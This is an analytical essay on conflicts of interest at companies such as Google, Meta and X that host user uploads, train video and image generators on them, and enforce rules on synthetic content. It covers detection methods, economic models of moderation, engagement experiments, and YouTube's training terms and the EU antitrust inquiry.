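# Companies that both police and profit from synthetic content

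## The three roles and why they conflict

Synthetic content is images, video, audio or text that a generative model has made or substantially altered. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey of technical methods by the US standards agency NIST, defines it in nearly the same way and divides its life into creation, publication and consumption. A generator (a model or tool such as Google's Veo) makes the content, users and publishers put it online, and an audience sees it.

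Several of the largest internet companies own both a generator and the site where people post what it makes. Such a company can be a host that carries users' uploads, a trainer that uses those uploads to train models, and an enforcer that writes and applies the rules on synthetic content. A dual-role company is one that enforces rules on synthetic content while earning money from that content or from the tools that make it.

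### One video, start to finish

A hypothetical example shows how the roles meet. A woodworker films herself cutting a dovetail joint and uploads the video. The site's terms, which she accepts, license the company to store, copy and show it, and may be broad enough to cover training AI models too (Google has confirmed that it trains models on part of YouTube's library). The company's engineers add her video to the training set for a video generator, along with many others. The generator learns from these videos how hands, chisels and wood shavings look and move.

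Some months later, a stranger asks the generator for a calm workshop scene in which a woman explains dovetails. The clip looks a lot like the woodworker's, and the stranger uploads it to the same site. The company must decide whether to keep the clip up, whether to label it, how widely to recommend it and whether to give the stranger a share of the advertising revenue. The same company also handles any complaint from the woodworker.

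Any host would have a financial interest in the answer, because a popular clip sells advertisements whoever made it. The dual-role company has more at stake, because a strict ruling makes its generator less useful to the stranger, who may be a paying customer, and draws attention to the data the generator was trained on.

The table shows which roles each company holds. The third column lists generators that each company builds or offers. How far users' uploads feed these generators depends on each company's terms, which vary.

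| Company | What it hosts | Its generator | Rules it enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | YouTube | Veo | YouTube's |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Meta AI's image and video tools | Meta's, across all three |
| X and xAI | X | Grok's image tool | X's |
| ByteDance | TikTok | AI Alive, among others | TikTok's |
| OpenAI | The Sora app, until April 2026 | Sora | Sora's, while the app ran |
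| Deezer | Music streaming | None known | Its own |
| Tidal | Music streaming | None known | Its own |

OpenAI, by contrast, had a generator before it became a host. It then built what AP (2026) described as a social media app for sharing short AI videos. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company hoped the app would start a social network for the AI era. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* dates the end of the app and website to April 26, 2026.

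The table includes Deezer and Tidal for comparison because neither appears to own a music generator. But Deezer built its own tool for detecting synthetic music, and Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026) reported that Deezer was moving to license the tool to the rest of the industry. A company that sells detection has a commercial reason to find a lot of synthetic music and to publicise how much there is.

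### What an enforcer can do

The earliest intervention is for the generator to refuse a request, so that the content is never made. *Moderating Synthetic Content* (Fisher, Howard and Kira, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's image tool DALL-E, which had guardrails against requests for pictures of real people, including election candidates. The paper also explains that refusal is not enough, because users find ways around guardrails, developers can remove them from open models, and a clip made as harmless fiction can later circulate as fact. Hosts therefore still have a responsibility of their own.

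Once content is online, the enforcer can remove it, label it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or demonetize it (leave it up but deny its maker a share of revenue). Deezer (2025) labels fully synthetic tracks and demotes them by leaving them out of its recommendations. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the publishing site Medium has stricter rules. Medium withholds algorithmic promotion from fully synthetic articles and bars AI-generated writing from its paid programme, and the paper found that writers expelled from the programme for breaking this rule cannot appeal.

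Anyone can see a label, and a user whose video is removed will usually notice. Demotion is much harder for outsiders to detect, because a video may get few views for other reasons, such as being dull. A company that wanted to be lenient with profitable synthetic content could do so with the least risk of being noticed in its recommendations.

### What forty platforms say they do

Gao and colleagues recorded which of these measures social platforms had put in writing. They picked 40 popular English-language services, half from an earlier study of moderation rules and half from a ranking of the most visited websites. Between April and June 2025 they scraped terms of service, community guidelines, help pages and company blogs, starting from about eight links per platform and following pages that mentioned AI. This produced 2,518 pages. Two researchers then checked each passage for relevance,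 leaving 431 passages from 29 platforms.

Of the 40 platforms, 27 explicitly described how they govern synthetic content. The other 13 left it to their general rules. The researchers sorted what they found into six kinds of rule:

- 25 platforms apply their existing rules, on impersonation or hate speech for instance, to synthetic content.
- 18 require or encourage users to disclose it, or label it themselves.
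- 17 offer users educational material, labelling tools or controls over how much of it they see.
- 14 control what their own AI tools produce and how users share the results.
- 6 limit the money people can make from it.
- 5 restrict posting or distribution in ways that go beyond their ordinary rules, up to the outright bans at Stack Overflow and Yelp.

Only nine platforms defined synthetic content or a related term, and their definitions vary widely. TikTok's covers any image, video or audio that machine learning has generated or modified, while the Japanese art site Pixiv counts only work made entirely or mostly by AI. A company that writes its own definition also decides how much material its rules cover.

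YouTube, TikTok, X and Meta's three services appear in neither of the two smallest groups in the results, the platforms that limit earnings from synthetic content and those that restrict posting it. Those groups consist mostly of sites for writers, artists and people sharing knowledge. DeviantArt and SoundCloud limit monetization even though they offer AI tools of their own, which is a reason for caution about concluding that companies with generators to promote avoid rules that would hurt them. A site may restrict synthetic work simply because its members care about human craft, whatever tools it owns.

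The study covers what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do, and it stops in mid-2025. Google funded the work and employs one of the researchers, which is a mild conflict of interest. However, the team published its dataset, so others can check the counts.

### How a company recognises synthetic content

Nearly all of these rules depend on knowing which uploads are synthetic. Companies use three techniques to identify them, and each fails in a different way.

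Provenance data is information attached to a file that records how it was made. The main industry standard is C2PA, which users see as Content Credentials. Software adds a manifest, a set of statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. It then signs the manifest cryptographically and ties it to the file, so later tampering breaks the signature. Manifests are easy to remove, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths among the things that strip them. Although a manifest is evidence of how a file was made, its absence proves nothing. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that deterring people from removing manifests would require sites to treat every file without one as suspect, which is fair only once ordinary photographs carry manifests too.

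Even an intact manifest describes only a file's history, not whether its content is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses this distinction, and also that C2PA is led by industry and is not a government or international standard. Google and OpenAI both sit on its steering committee, so companies that own generators help set the standard for marking generated content.

An encoder adds a watermark by changing the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice, and a matching decoder detects it later. Because the watermark is part of the content itself, it survives most of the processing that destroys a manifest, but skilled attackers can still remove it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), cites methods that erase watermarks almost completely with little damage to picture or sound. It also describes attacks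 that add a false watermark to a genuine photograph so that it looks synthetic.

Watermarks also pose a problem for outsiders trying to check a company, because only someone with the decoder can read them. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Watermarking* that by September 2025 only Google, Meta and Amazon had deployed imperceptible watermarks, and of these only Amazon had opened its detector to the public. Young and colleagues warn that an attacker who can query a decoder freely can learn how to defeat the watermark, which is a good reason to keep decoders private. But when a decoder is private, the public has to take the company's word for what its own generator made.

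Detectors are classifiers trained to spot the statistical traces that generators leave behind, so they need no cooperation from whoever made the content. Young and colleagues put the accuracy of Microsoft's in-house detectors at roughly 95% for known generators when nobody is trying to fool them, and cite research in which off-the-shelf image detectors fell below 70% precision on hard tests. Deezer's detector also depends on familiar sources, recognising only songs from certain tools, according to Michigan Public (2025).

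A detector that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about many of the videos it flags. Suppose it is right that often about both real and synthetic videos, and one upload in ten is synthetic. Out of 1,000 uploads, it will correctly flag 95 of the 100 synthetic ones but also flag 45 of the 900 real ones, so nearly a third of the flagged videos will be real. An enforcer has to choose between missing more synthetic videos and wrongly accusing more people, and a company's interests can influence that choice without anyone breaking a rule.

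### The case for one company doing all three

The owner of a generator is well placed to police its output. Only the owner can refuse a harmful request before there is anything to upload, and it can mark everything the generator makes at the moment of creation. Gao and colleagues found nine platforms that said they automatically label content from their own tools, and five of them (YouTube, TikTok and Meta's three platforms) said they also watermark it. TikTok runs a final safety check when a user decides to post an AI Alive clip, which a toolmaker that didn't run the platform could not do.

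Detection should improve as well, because detectors do best on generators they were trained on, and a generator's owner can produce as many training examples as it likes. Fisher and colleagues cite an argument by Knott and others that AI providers also have a selfish reason to build good detectors, since models can deteriorate when they train on their own output. A company that trains on uploads wants to know which of them are synthetic, so here its second interest supports enforcement.

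These advantages are real but limited. They apply to the company's own generator and do little about clips from open models or from rivals that add no marks. Some do not require one company to own both the generator and the platform. Meta has said it is building tools to read the marks that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock attach to images, and any other host could do the same. Only the generator's owner can refuse to make a clip, and it could keep that power while somebody else judged what happens after upload.

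### Conflict of interest and bias

A conflict of interest exists when a second interest, such as revenue, could sway a judgment meant to serve another purpose. A judge who owns shares in a company that appears before her has a conflict even if she rules fairly. Showing that she was biased requires separate evidence that the shares changed her ruling.

OpenAI's handling of text watermarks shows how hard that evidence can be to get. The company developed a watermark for ChatGPT's text but decided not to deploy it. Fábrega and colleagues report that OpenAI worried about false positives, stigma for non-native speakers who use the tool legitimately, and how easily people could remove the mark. These are sound objections, but 30% of users in a survey had also said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its output, and the possible loss of usage was reportedly among the reasons for the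 decision. A company with no revenue at stake might have reached the same conclusion, so outsiders cannot tell from the decision alone whether principle or commercial interest drove it.

Commercial interest can also favour strict enforcement. Carlon (2024), in *The Power of Spam Policies*, argues that platforms' wish to hold users' attention leads them both to rush out AI features and to remove low-quality AI posts as spam, under policies vague enough to cover almost anything.

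For any particular decision, the question is whether the company would have decided differently without the second interest. Nobody can rerun the decision without that interest, so the answer has to come from comparisons. One is with hosts that have no generator, although Deezer is an imperfect control because it sells detection. A closer comparison is between how a company treats its own generator's output and how it treats a rival's, because the site, rules and staff are the same. Internal documents, when they surface, can be better evidence still, since they may record the reasons people gave before they had to defend the decision in public.

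## Working out which way the money pulls

To find out whether a dual-role company's interests favour strict or lenient enforcement of a particular rule, list what the company would gain and lose by enforcing it. Suppose the rule bans synthetic clips that imitate real people without their consent. A company that only hosts videos has three amounts to estimate:

- L, the loss it avoids by removing the clips, such as fines, legal claims, and users and advertisers who would otherwise leave.
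- R, the revenue it gives up, mostly from advertisements shown with the clips.
- C, the cost of finding and reviewing them, including appeals.

A host that cares only about profit removes the clips when L is greater than R + C.

If the company also owns a generator, removal has another cost, G, which is the revenue the generator loses when users can no longer post what they make with it. If the company trains models on uploads, removal may also bring a gain, D, because fewer synthetic clips end up in its training data. The company then removes the clips when L + D is greater than R + C + G.

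The table works through an example. The figures are invented and could stand for millions of dollars a month.

| Company | Gain from removal | Cost of removal | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host only | L = 3.5 | R + C = 2 + 1 = 3 | Remove |
| Host with a generator | L = 3.5 | R + C + G = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | Keep |
| Host with a generator that trains on uploads | L + D = 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 | R + C + G = 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | Remove |

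The generator reverses the decision because the host's gain from removal (3.5) only slightly exceeded the cost (3). If L had been 10, all three companies would have removed the clips.

Harm to other people affects the company's decision only through L. Suppose a clip with a fake endorsement costs a shop owner 20 in lost trade, and there is a 5% chance that she sues the company and recovers it all. The clip adds 1 to L, and the company ignores the other 19. A host with no generator would ignore the 19 as well, so a decision can be bad for the public even when the generator has no influence on it.

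Companies seldom publish these amounts, although Meta's internal limits on how much revenue scam enforcement could cost are an exception. Outsiders can estimate them roughly from maximum fines, advertising prices, view counts and the generator's fees. R should be net of the revenue from whatever people watch instead. If a viewer who can't see the fake clip watches a real one with just as many advertisements, the company loses nothing.

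### Advertising and subscriptions

A host's revenue model affects how strictly it moderates, even if it has no generator. In *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang modelled a platform whose users post content of varying extremeness, spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. More extreme users enjoy posting more. Each user gets the same benefit, v, from reading, but loses some of it for each post more extreme than her own. When the platform removes a user's content, that user leaves.

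Suppose v is 0.32 and people get almost no pleasure from posting. Without moderation, only the 40% of potential users above 0.6 on the scale stay, because everyone milder finds the site too unpleasant. If the platform removes everything above 0.8, it loses the most extreme fifth, but everyone else now finds the site worth joining, so the audience doubles to 80%.

A platform funded by advertising earns from the size of its audience, so it would remove only enough content for the mildest users to join for free. A platform that charges a fee would have to remove more to get those users to pay. But a subscription platform can sometimes do well by not moderating and charging a smaller group of more extreme users. Liu and colleagues therefore found that advertising platforms are more likely to moderate than subscription platforms, but are less strict when they do.

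They also found that an advertising platform may not benefit from better moderation technology, because more accurate removal can shrink its user base, while a subscription platform always benefits. So if a company funded by advertising is slow to improve its detectors, the reason may not be that it also has a generator.

### Why limited moderation can be best

Lenient enforcement isn't necessarily bad for viewers. In *Moderating Content-Hosting Platforms*, Ng and Taylor (2025) modelled a sender who pays to join a platform, learns whether a product is good, and then makes a video about it. She wants viewers to buy the product either way. Viewers can't check her claim, but they can see how much effort she put into the video. A moderator inspects a random share of videos and deletes any that are false.

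Suppose a sale is worth 10 to the sender. Without inspections, a liar would profit from any video that cost less than 10 to make. An honest sender would have to spend 10 to be believed, so she would have no reason to join. If the moderator inspects 60% of videos, a liar can expect to earn only 4 before costs. An honest sender can then prove herself by spending 4 and keep 6. At an inspection rate of 90%, she needs to spend only 1 and keeps 9.

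More inspection therefore attracts more senders, but each makes less effort. This hurts viewers if effort makes videos more entertaining or easier to follow. Ng and Taylor show that the best inspection rate can be well below 100% even when inspections cost nothing, both for a moderator who wants profit and for one who cares about everyone's welfare.

When AI makes false messages easy to generate, viewers have less reason to trust what they see, and the moderator has to inspect more to make honest communication possible. In extreme cases, honest communication breaks down altogether. A platform that kept its old inspection rate as generators improved would be inspecting too little, even if that rate had been justified before.

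### When AI content becomes more profitable

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) examines rules that require creators to disclose their use of AI. In the model, creators choose between working by hand and using AI, which is cheaper and may produce better or worse content. The platform takes a commission and decides whether to require disclosure and how heavily to penalise creators who don't comply. Viewers value content less when it carries an AI label, by an amount that depends on the subject, and less still if the platform catches the creator hiding the use of AI.

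Requiring disclosure is profitable only when the quality of AI content and the savings it offers are both moderate. If AI content is poor, the rule mostly discourages people from using AI and does little to increase engagement. If it is excellent, labels reduce the value of some of the platform's best material.

The most profitable penalty also changes as AI improves. The paper's illustrative values include a 30% commission, a detector that is right 60% of the time, and human work that costs half of what it earns. If AI then halves a creator's costs, the formulas give these results:

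- While AI content is worth less than about 1.3 times as much as human content, the platform does best to prevent concealment entirely.
- Between about 1.3 and 1.9 times, it does best with a penalty that lets some creators hide their use of AI.
- Above about 1.9 times, it does best with no penalty.

Better detection can also reduce profit, because it puts labels on content that viewers would value more unlabeled. Creators as a group always earn less under mandatory disclosure.

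The platform in this model doesn't own a generator. It becomes more lenient only because AI content brings in more revenue (a higher R). So if a dual-role company relaxes its rules as AI improves, that alone isn't evidence that owning a generator influenced the decision.

### What cleaner training data is worth

D exists because of model collapse, in which generators get worse when they train on synthetic content. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models how a platform might prevent this by paying creators.

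Viewers in this model want different versions of the same thing, such as a picture of a dog playing with a tennis ball. A creator can make a picture to her own taste at some cost, or take whatever the generator produces for free. Because no generator perfectly reproduces the range of tastes, the site ends up with too many pictures of some kinds and too few of others.

The platform responds by paying a fixed bonus for any picture that earns more than a certain amount. Pictures that cater to neglected tastes face less competition, so they earn more and are more likely to qualify. The bonus encourages people to make these pictures by hand, and the platform doesn't need to detect AI.

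Chaimanowong simulated ten periods, training each new generator on the content of the period before. Viewers' tastes clustered around two points, -2 and +2. By the tenth period, without a bonus, most content had drifted to around 0, where there were few viewers. With the most profitable bonus tried, total profit was about 8% higher over the ten periods and about 14% higher in the last one.

These percentages overstate D, because some of the gain comes from giving viewers a better range of content in each period. D can also be small if the generator is good. In another of the paper's examples, the generator is fairly well trained, and the most profitable policy is to pay no bonus and let everyone use AI.

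Another reason to doubt that D will lead to much removal is that a company able to recognise a synthetic clip well enough to remove it can instead leave it up and exclude it from the training set. The company then gets most of D without losing R or G. In the worked example, it would go back to keeping the clips. D gives the company a stronger reason to remove, demote or demonetize synthetic content when that content is driving away the people whose work the company wants to train on.

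None of these four models covers a company that hosts content, trains a generator on it and enforces rules on what the generator makes. Liu and colleagues leave generators out. In Ng and Taylor's model, and in Wu, Zhang and Mehra's, AI is a tool that creators use, and the platform earns nothing from supplying it. Chaimanowong assumes a platform with "no control over the GenAI model".

Chaimanowong's review of earlier work mentions platforms that supply AI tools themselves. Luo, Manzoor and Yang (2025) found that a platform that adapts a generator for its customers makes the most profit when it doesn't compensate creators. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argued that platforms should charge for AI tools, because otherwise low-quality creators would adopt them in large numbers and drive better ones away. Neither result, as the review describes it, concerns how strictly a platform would police its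 own tool's output. The comparison with G and D is a way to organise evidence about such companies, but nobody has yet derived it from a full model of their behaviour.

### Does harmful content raise engagement?

If harmful content keeps people on a site, removing it costs revenue and R is large. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this without the platforms' cooperation. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on a computer. After two weeks, the extension began a six-week period of hiding toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group. It counted text as toxic if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten people would call it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

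The extension hid 7% of the posts, comments and replies that the treated group would have seen. Overall engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect, but some individual measures fell further. Time on Facebook dropped by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. People saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. The researchers estimated the lost revenue at about $440 across all users, based on advertising prices at the time.

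Some of the lost time went to competitors. The treated group spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit. R may therefore be larger for a company that acts alone than for one whose competitors enforce the same rule.

People in the experiment who saw less toxic content also wrote less of it, and the average toxicity of their posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. A platform might miss this benefit if it looked only at the posts it removed.

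People may click on a post out of curiosity and still wish they hadn't seen it. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, but there was some evidence that they would want more money to read hateful posts than neutral ones.

L includes advertisers who leave, but this threat may fade quickly. Many advertisers raised concerns after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that the average price of a thousand ad views on the platform fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024.

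A larger experiment found that platforms can make feeds safer without losing much engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. The alternatives included promoting constructive posts, demoting toxic ones and adding reliable news. Jigsaw, part of Google, helped fund two of them. On average, people with the new feeds spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Hostility between supporters of the two US parties fell slightly.

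The first experiment only hid the harmful posts, while the second moved better posts up or added new ones. If an enforcer replaces harmful posts with ones people want to see, R may be close to zero, or the enforcer may even gain revenue.

Removal can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues hid toxic posts from randomly chosen members of a group of 664 people for six weeks. These members felt lonelier, and their symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Hiding the same share of posts at random had no such effect. The researchers suggest that toxic posts often come from people users know or care about, so hiding the posts cuts users off from what those people are discussing. This is a reason not to assume that strict enforcement is good, although the study didn't measure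 harm to the targets of toxic posts.

All three experiments dealt with toxic or divisive content, and a synthetic clip may be neither. The closest evidence on R for synthetic content comes from Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*. They ran an AI detector on 995,629 LinkedIn posts and compared posts by the same author. Each 0.1 rise in the detector's score, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that held across the whole scale, a post written entirely by AI would get about 16% more than one written without AI.

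Ten features of the posts accounted for 92% of this association, mainly that AI-assisted posts were longer and had fewer links. The study was observational, so authors may have used AI for posts that would have done well anyway. Authors who increased their use of AI posted 11% more often, but those who cut back posted 4% more often too, so AI may not explain the increase.

It is less clear how much engagement a platform loses by labelling synthetic content. Wu, Ng and colleagues cite a study in which AI labels reduced engagement on TikTok, but *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between labelled and unlabelled synthetic posts on the platform. The second finding is weak evidence that labels don't reduce engagement, because creators had added almost all the labels themselves, and those posts may have differed from unlabelled ones in other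 ways.

### Predictions to test

If profit from its generator influences how a company polices content, the company should be more lenient towards clips made with that generator than towards equally harmful clips made with a rival's. A host without a generator has no such reason to favour either. Testers could check this by reporting pairs of similar clips, one from each generator, and recording how the company handles each. The company can recognise its own clips more easily than a rival's, so poor detection would be unlikely to explain leniency towards them.

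The difference should show up in borderline cases. When L is very high, as with content that could bring criminal charges, every company will probably remove the clip. Testers who use only flagrant violations could therefore find no bias even at a heavily biased company.

If owning a generator makes a host more lenient toward borderline synthetic content, its enforcement should loosen when it launches one, compared with that of similar hosts without one, and tighten again if it closes the tool. If all the hosts loosen enforcement together, rising revenue from better AI content is a more likely explanation.

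A dual-role company should sometimes be stricter than a pure host, most likely toward low-quality synthetic content that people make with other companies' tools and upload in bulk. By removing it, the company loses no G and probably little R, and it protects the supply of human work for training. Removal may also persuade some uploaders to switch to the company's own generator.

Such a company should also spend more on detection than a pure host of similar size, because it has training data to protect. Internal records could show whether it uses the detection results to inform viewers too. If it excludes clips from training because it has identified them as synthetic, but shows the same clips to the public without labels, it can't say the labels are missing because it couldn't recognise the clips as synthetic.

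## Checking the terms on which uploads train the models

Outsiders can rarely see which clips a company keeps out of its training data. The terms on which it takes everyone's uploads are public, though, so they are a good place to start checking a real company. Six questions cover most of what matters:

1. Does the licence that users grant when they upload permit training?
2. Did the company tell users that it trains on their uploads?
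3. Can users refuse and still use the site?
4. Does a refusal cover the company's own models, or only other companies'?
5. Does the company pay for the use?
6. Do rival developers get the same access?

Bad terms show what the company could lose from a stricter rule on consent, but they aren't evidence that it enforces its rules unfairly.

### What YouTube's licence permits

Under YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023), still in force in early 2026, uploaders keep ownership of their videos but grant YouTube a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use them, copy them and prepare derivative works from them. The licence also covers the business of YouTube's affiliates, which are the other companies in the Alphabet group. The terms don't mention AI training, but the European Commission's December 2025 press release, *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, treats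 permission to train generative models as something uploaders must grant.

The wording is much older than the generators. YouTube (2006) used nearly the same words, and said it needed the licence so other sites could embed its videos and that its right to redistribute a video ended as soon as the user removed it. Under the 2023 terms, the licence lasts for a "commercially reasonable" period after removal, and YouTube may keep copies on its servers without showing them. Deleting a video also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

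An uploader who thinks the licence doesn't cover training a commercial video generator would have little to gain by suing. Except where the law requires otherwise, the terms cap YouTube's liability at the greater of $500 and what it paid her in the previous year. She must also bring the claim within a year, in Santa Clara County, California.

### Whether users knew

YouTube disclosed in a September 2024 blog post that it used uploads to develop AI tools. According to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’*, the post attracted little attention until CNBC covered the subject in June 2025. Google then confirmed that it trained Veo 3 and its general-purpose model, Gemini, on YouTube videos.

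Net Influencer's *YouTube Confirms Google’s Use Of Platform Videos For AI Training* reported that Google uses only a subset of YouTube's 20 billion videos and honours agreements with particular creators and media companies. Google didn't give the size of the subset, but even 1% would be 200 million videos.

YouTube promises advance notice when it materially changes its terms. The licence in those terms was already broad enough for Google to begin training on uploads without changing it, so the promise did not require Google to give notice. A company can therefore follow its own notice rules and still leave most uploaders unaware of the training.

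A company spokesperson defended training on uploads by saying, "We've always used YouTube content to make our products better," and added that AI hadn't changed this. That is a reasonable defence for recommendations or automatic dubbing, which help uploaders reach viewers, but it is weaker for Veo, whose clips can compete with the uploaders' own videos.

### Refusal, payment and access for rivals

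YouTube lets uploaders decide whether other companies may train on their videos. YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* describes a setting that is off by default. A channel owner can turn it on for particular companies or for all listed companies, including any added later. YouTube may then share a video if every other rights holder has also agreed. The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train* listed 17 companies at launch, including OpenAI, Meta, ByteDance and xAI.

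Google offers no such setting for its own models. An uploader who objects to Google's training has to stop uploading, and it may be too late to keep old videos out of a model by removing them.

YouTube's reason for the setting is that creators should control how their content is used. That principle should apply to Google too. YouTube warns on its help page that it can't control what outsiders do with a video once they have it. This justifies extra caution about outsiders, but it doesn't explain why uploaders get no say in whether Google trains on their videos.

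The obstacle is probably not technical either. YouTube already records whether outside companies have permission to train on each video, and publishes this through a public interface. Google could keep a similar record for itself and check it before assembling a training set.

The terms say that the agreement does not entitle uploaders to payment. YouTube shares advertising revenue with many of them under separate agreements, but the Commission says that Google pays them nothing for training use. YouTube doesn't arrange for outside companies to pay them either. The agreements that Google says it honours suggest that large rights holders can negotiate terms that ordinary uploaders can't.

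Rivals may not download videos or collect them by automated means without YouTube's permission. The Commission describes them as barred from training on YouTube content, which is a slight overstatement because the third-party setting can give them access. But that setting is off by default and involves no payment, so it is unlikely to give them anything close to Google's access.

The ban on scraping protects uploaders from companies they never dealt with, and it also protects Google's lead. The rule alone can't show which effect Google cared about.

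### The European Commission's inquiry

The Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation (case AT.40983) in December 2025. One part concerns Google's use of publishers' articles to generate answers in its search engine. The Commission is also examining whether Google abuses a dominant position by training on YouTube uploads without paying uploaders fairly or letting them refuse, while barring rival developers from using the uploads. Opening a case doesn't mean that the Commission has found a breach, and the investigation has no legal deadline.

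The case was still open in late October 2026, and the steps reported that year concerned search. In June, Google gave publishers a way to keep their content out of its AI search features without losing their ordinary ranking. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Google did this on the day the UK ordered it to offer such an option. The Commission then asked publishers whether they would use it, since leaving the AI answers may also mean losing the most prominent part of the results page. In October, five French trade groups brought further evidence about those answers, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), which puts the maximum fine at 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

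The search case shows that Google can separate access to a service from permission to use content for AI when a regulator insists. It also shows that the third question needs a practical answer, because a right to refuse is worth little if people lose their audience when they use it.

The two complaints about YouTube could lead to opposite remedies. Giving uploaders a right to refuse would reduce the number of companies training on their videos, while giving rivals the same access as Google would increase it. The second remedy might improve competition between generators but leave the woodworker from the opening example with less control.

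### How Meta and X compare

In April 2025, Meta announced that it would train its AI models on public posts and comments by adults in the EU, and on their conversations with its chatbot. It excluded private messages between friends and family. It notified users in its apps and by email, with a link to an objection form, and said it would honour every objection. Training began on May 27.

Meta relied on "legitimate interests", a basis in EU data protection law that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people's rights. Anyone who didn't object was therefore included. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on May 23, 2025, partly because Meta was using only public posts and people could object. In August, a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's application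 because the matter wasn't urgent. Both rulings were interim, so neither settled whether the training was lawful.

Objecting can't undo training that has already happened, and Meta may still use other people's posts that mention or picture the person who objected. The option to object also depends on where people live. Meta told an Australian Senate inquiry in September 2024 that it offered Australians no equivalent choice.

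In November 2024, X added a licence term that expressly covers training AI models. Its terms also treat use of the site as sufficient payment for the content people post. X had already introduced a setting, on by default, that allowed training of Grok, xAI's model. Many users learned of the setting only when others pointed it out in July 2024.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises X in the EU, took the company to court the following month. X agreed not to use Europeans' posts collected between May 7 and August 1 of that year. The regulator opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025. Two months later, X barred outside developers from using its posts to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products are built on.

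| Question | YouTube, 2026 | Meta in the EU, 2025 | X, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for training | Broad upload licence | Legitimate interests | Licence that names AI training |
| How users could learn of it | Blog post and press coverage | Notices in apps and by email | Default setting, later the terms |
| Refusing the company's own training | Not possible | Objection form | Setting that users can turn off |
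| Payment for training | None for ordinary uploaders | None | None |
| Rivals' access | Only with rights holders' permission | No scraping without permission | No training of foundation models |

YouTube does worst on the most important question here, whether users can refuse the company's own training. Meta and X both gave at least some users a way to do so. The difference may be due more to regulators than to the companies' attitudes. Meta paused an earlier European plan in 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, then returned with a clearer notice and a simpler form.

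### How likeness detection works

YouTube offers people a different kind of control, over synthetic videos that imitate them. Its likeness detection tool searches new uploads for an enrolled person's face. The tool expanded from members of YouTube's revenue-sharing programme in late 2025 to politicians, officials and journalists in March 2026, and to all adults by that autumn (Stout, 2026, *Made on YouTube 2026*).

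To enrol, a person submits a government ID and a short video of her face. YouTube makes a template from that video and from images of her face in her own uploads. The system scans each new upload once and compares the faces in it with the templates. It has to detect everyone's face, but YouTube says it immediately discards the data for faces that don't match.

The person reviews a list of possible matches. She can leave a video up, file a copyright claim if it reuses her footage, or ask YouTube to remove it under its privacy rules. YouTube staff make the final decision and may keep a video up, for example if it is parody. The list can also include genuine footage of her, which the privacy rules don't let her remove.

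On December 4, 2026, YouTube began extending the tool to singing voices. Diab (2026) explains in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that the system looks for AI-generated content that simulates a participating artist's voice, and the artist can request its removal or leave it up. YouTube modelled the tool on Content ID, its system for finding copyrighted material. Flynn (2026) reports in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* that Content ID also lets rights holders earn money from matches, which the voice tool doesn't yet do. Diab told Flynn that control "may lead to future opportunities".

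### What YouTube may do with faces and voices

As of April 2026, YouTube said it kept users' face videos, legal names and templates for up to three years after they last signed in, and deleted them if users turned the tool off. Enrolled users can separately allow YouTube to use their face and voice templates to improve its likeness detection models, and can withdraw that permission later. Another optional setting lets Google use selfie videos to improve facial recognition and age estimation.

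YouTube says it doesn't train generative models on enrolment data without consent. Biometric Update reported that experts were still worried, because Google's general privacy policy allows it to train AI on public content, including biometric information. YouTube replied that it had never used the enrolment data this way. It had no plans to change the policy but was considering clearer wording in the tool.

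The specific promise is more reassuring than the general policy, but it covers less than an enrolled person might assume. It protects the selfie she submitted but doesn't withdraw the licence on her uploads, which may contain hundreds of hours of the same face and voice. Even if the woodworker refused every optional use of her enrolment data, Google could still train Veo on her videos.

### Protection from a risk the company helps create

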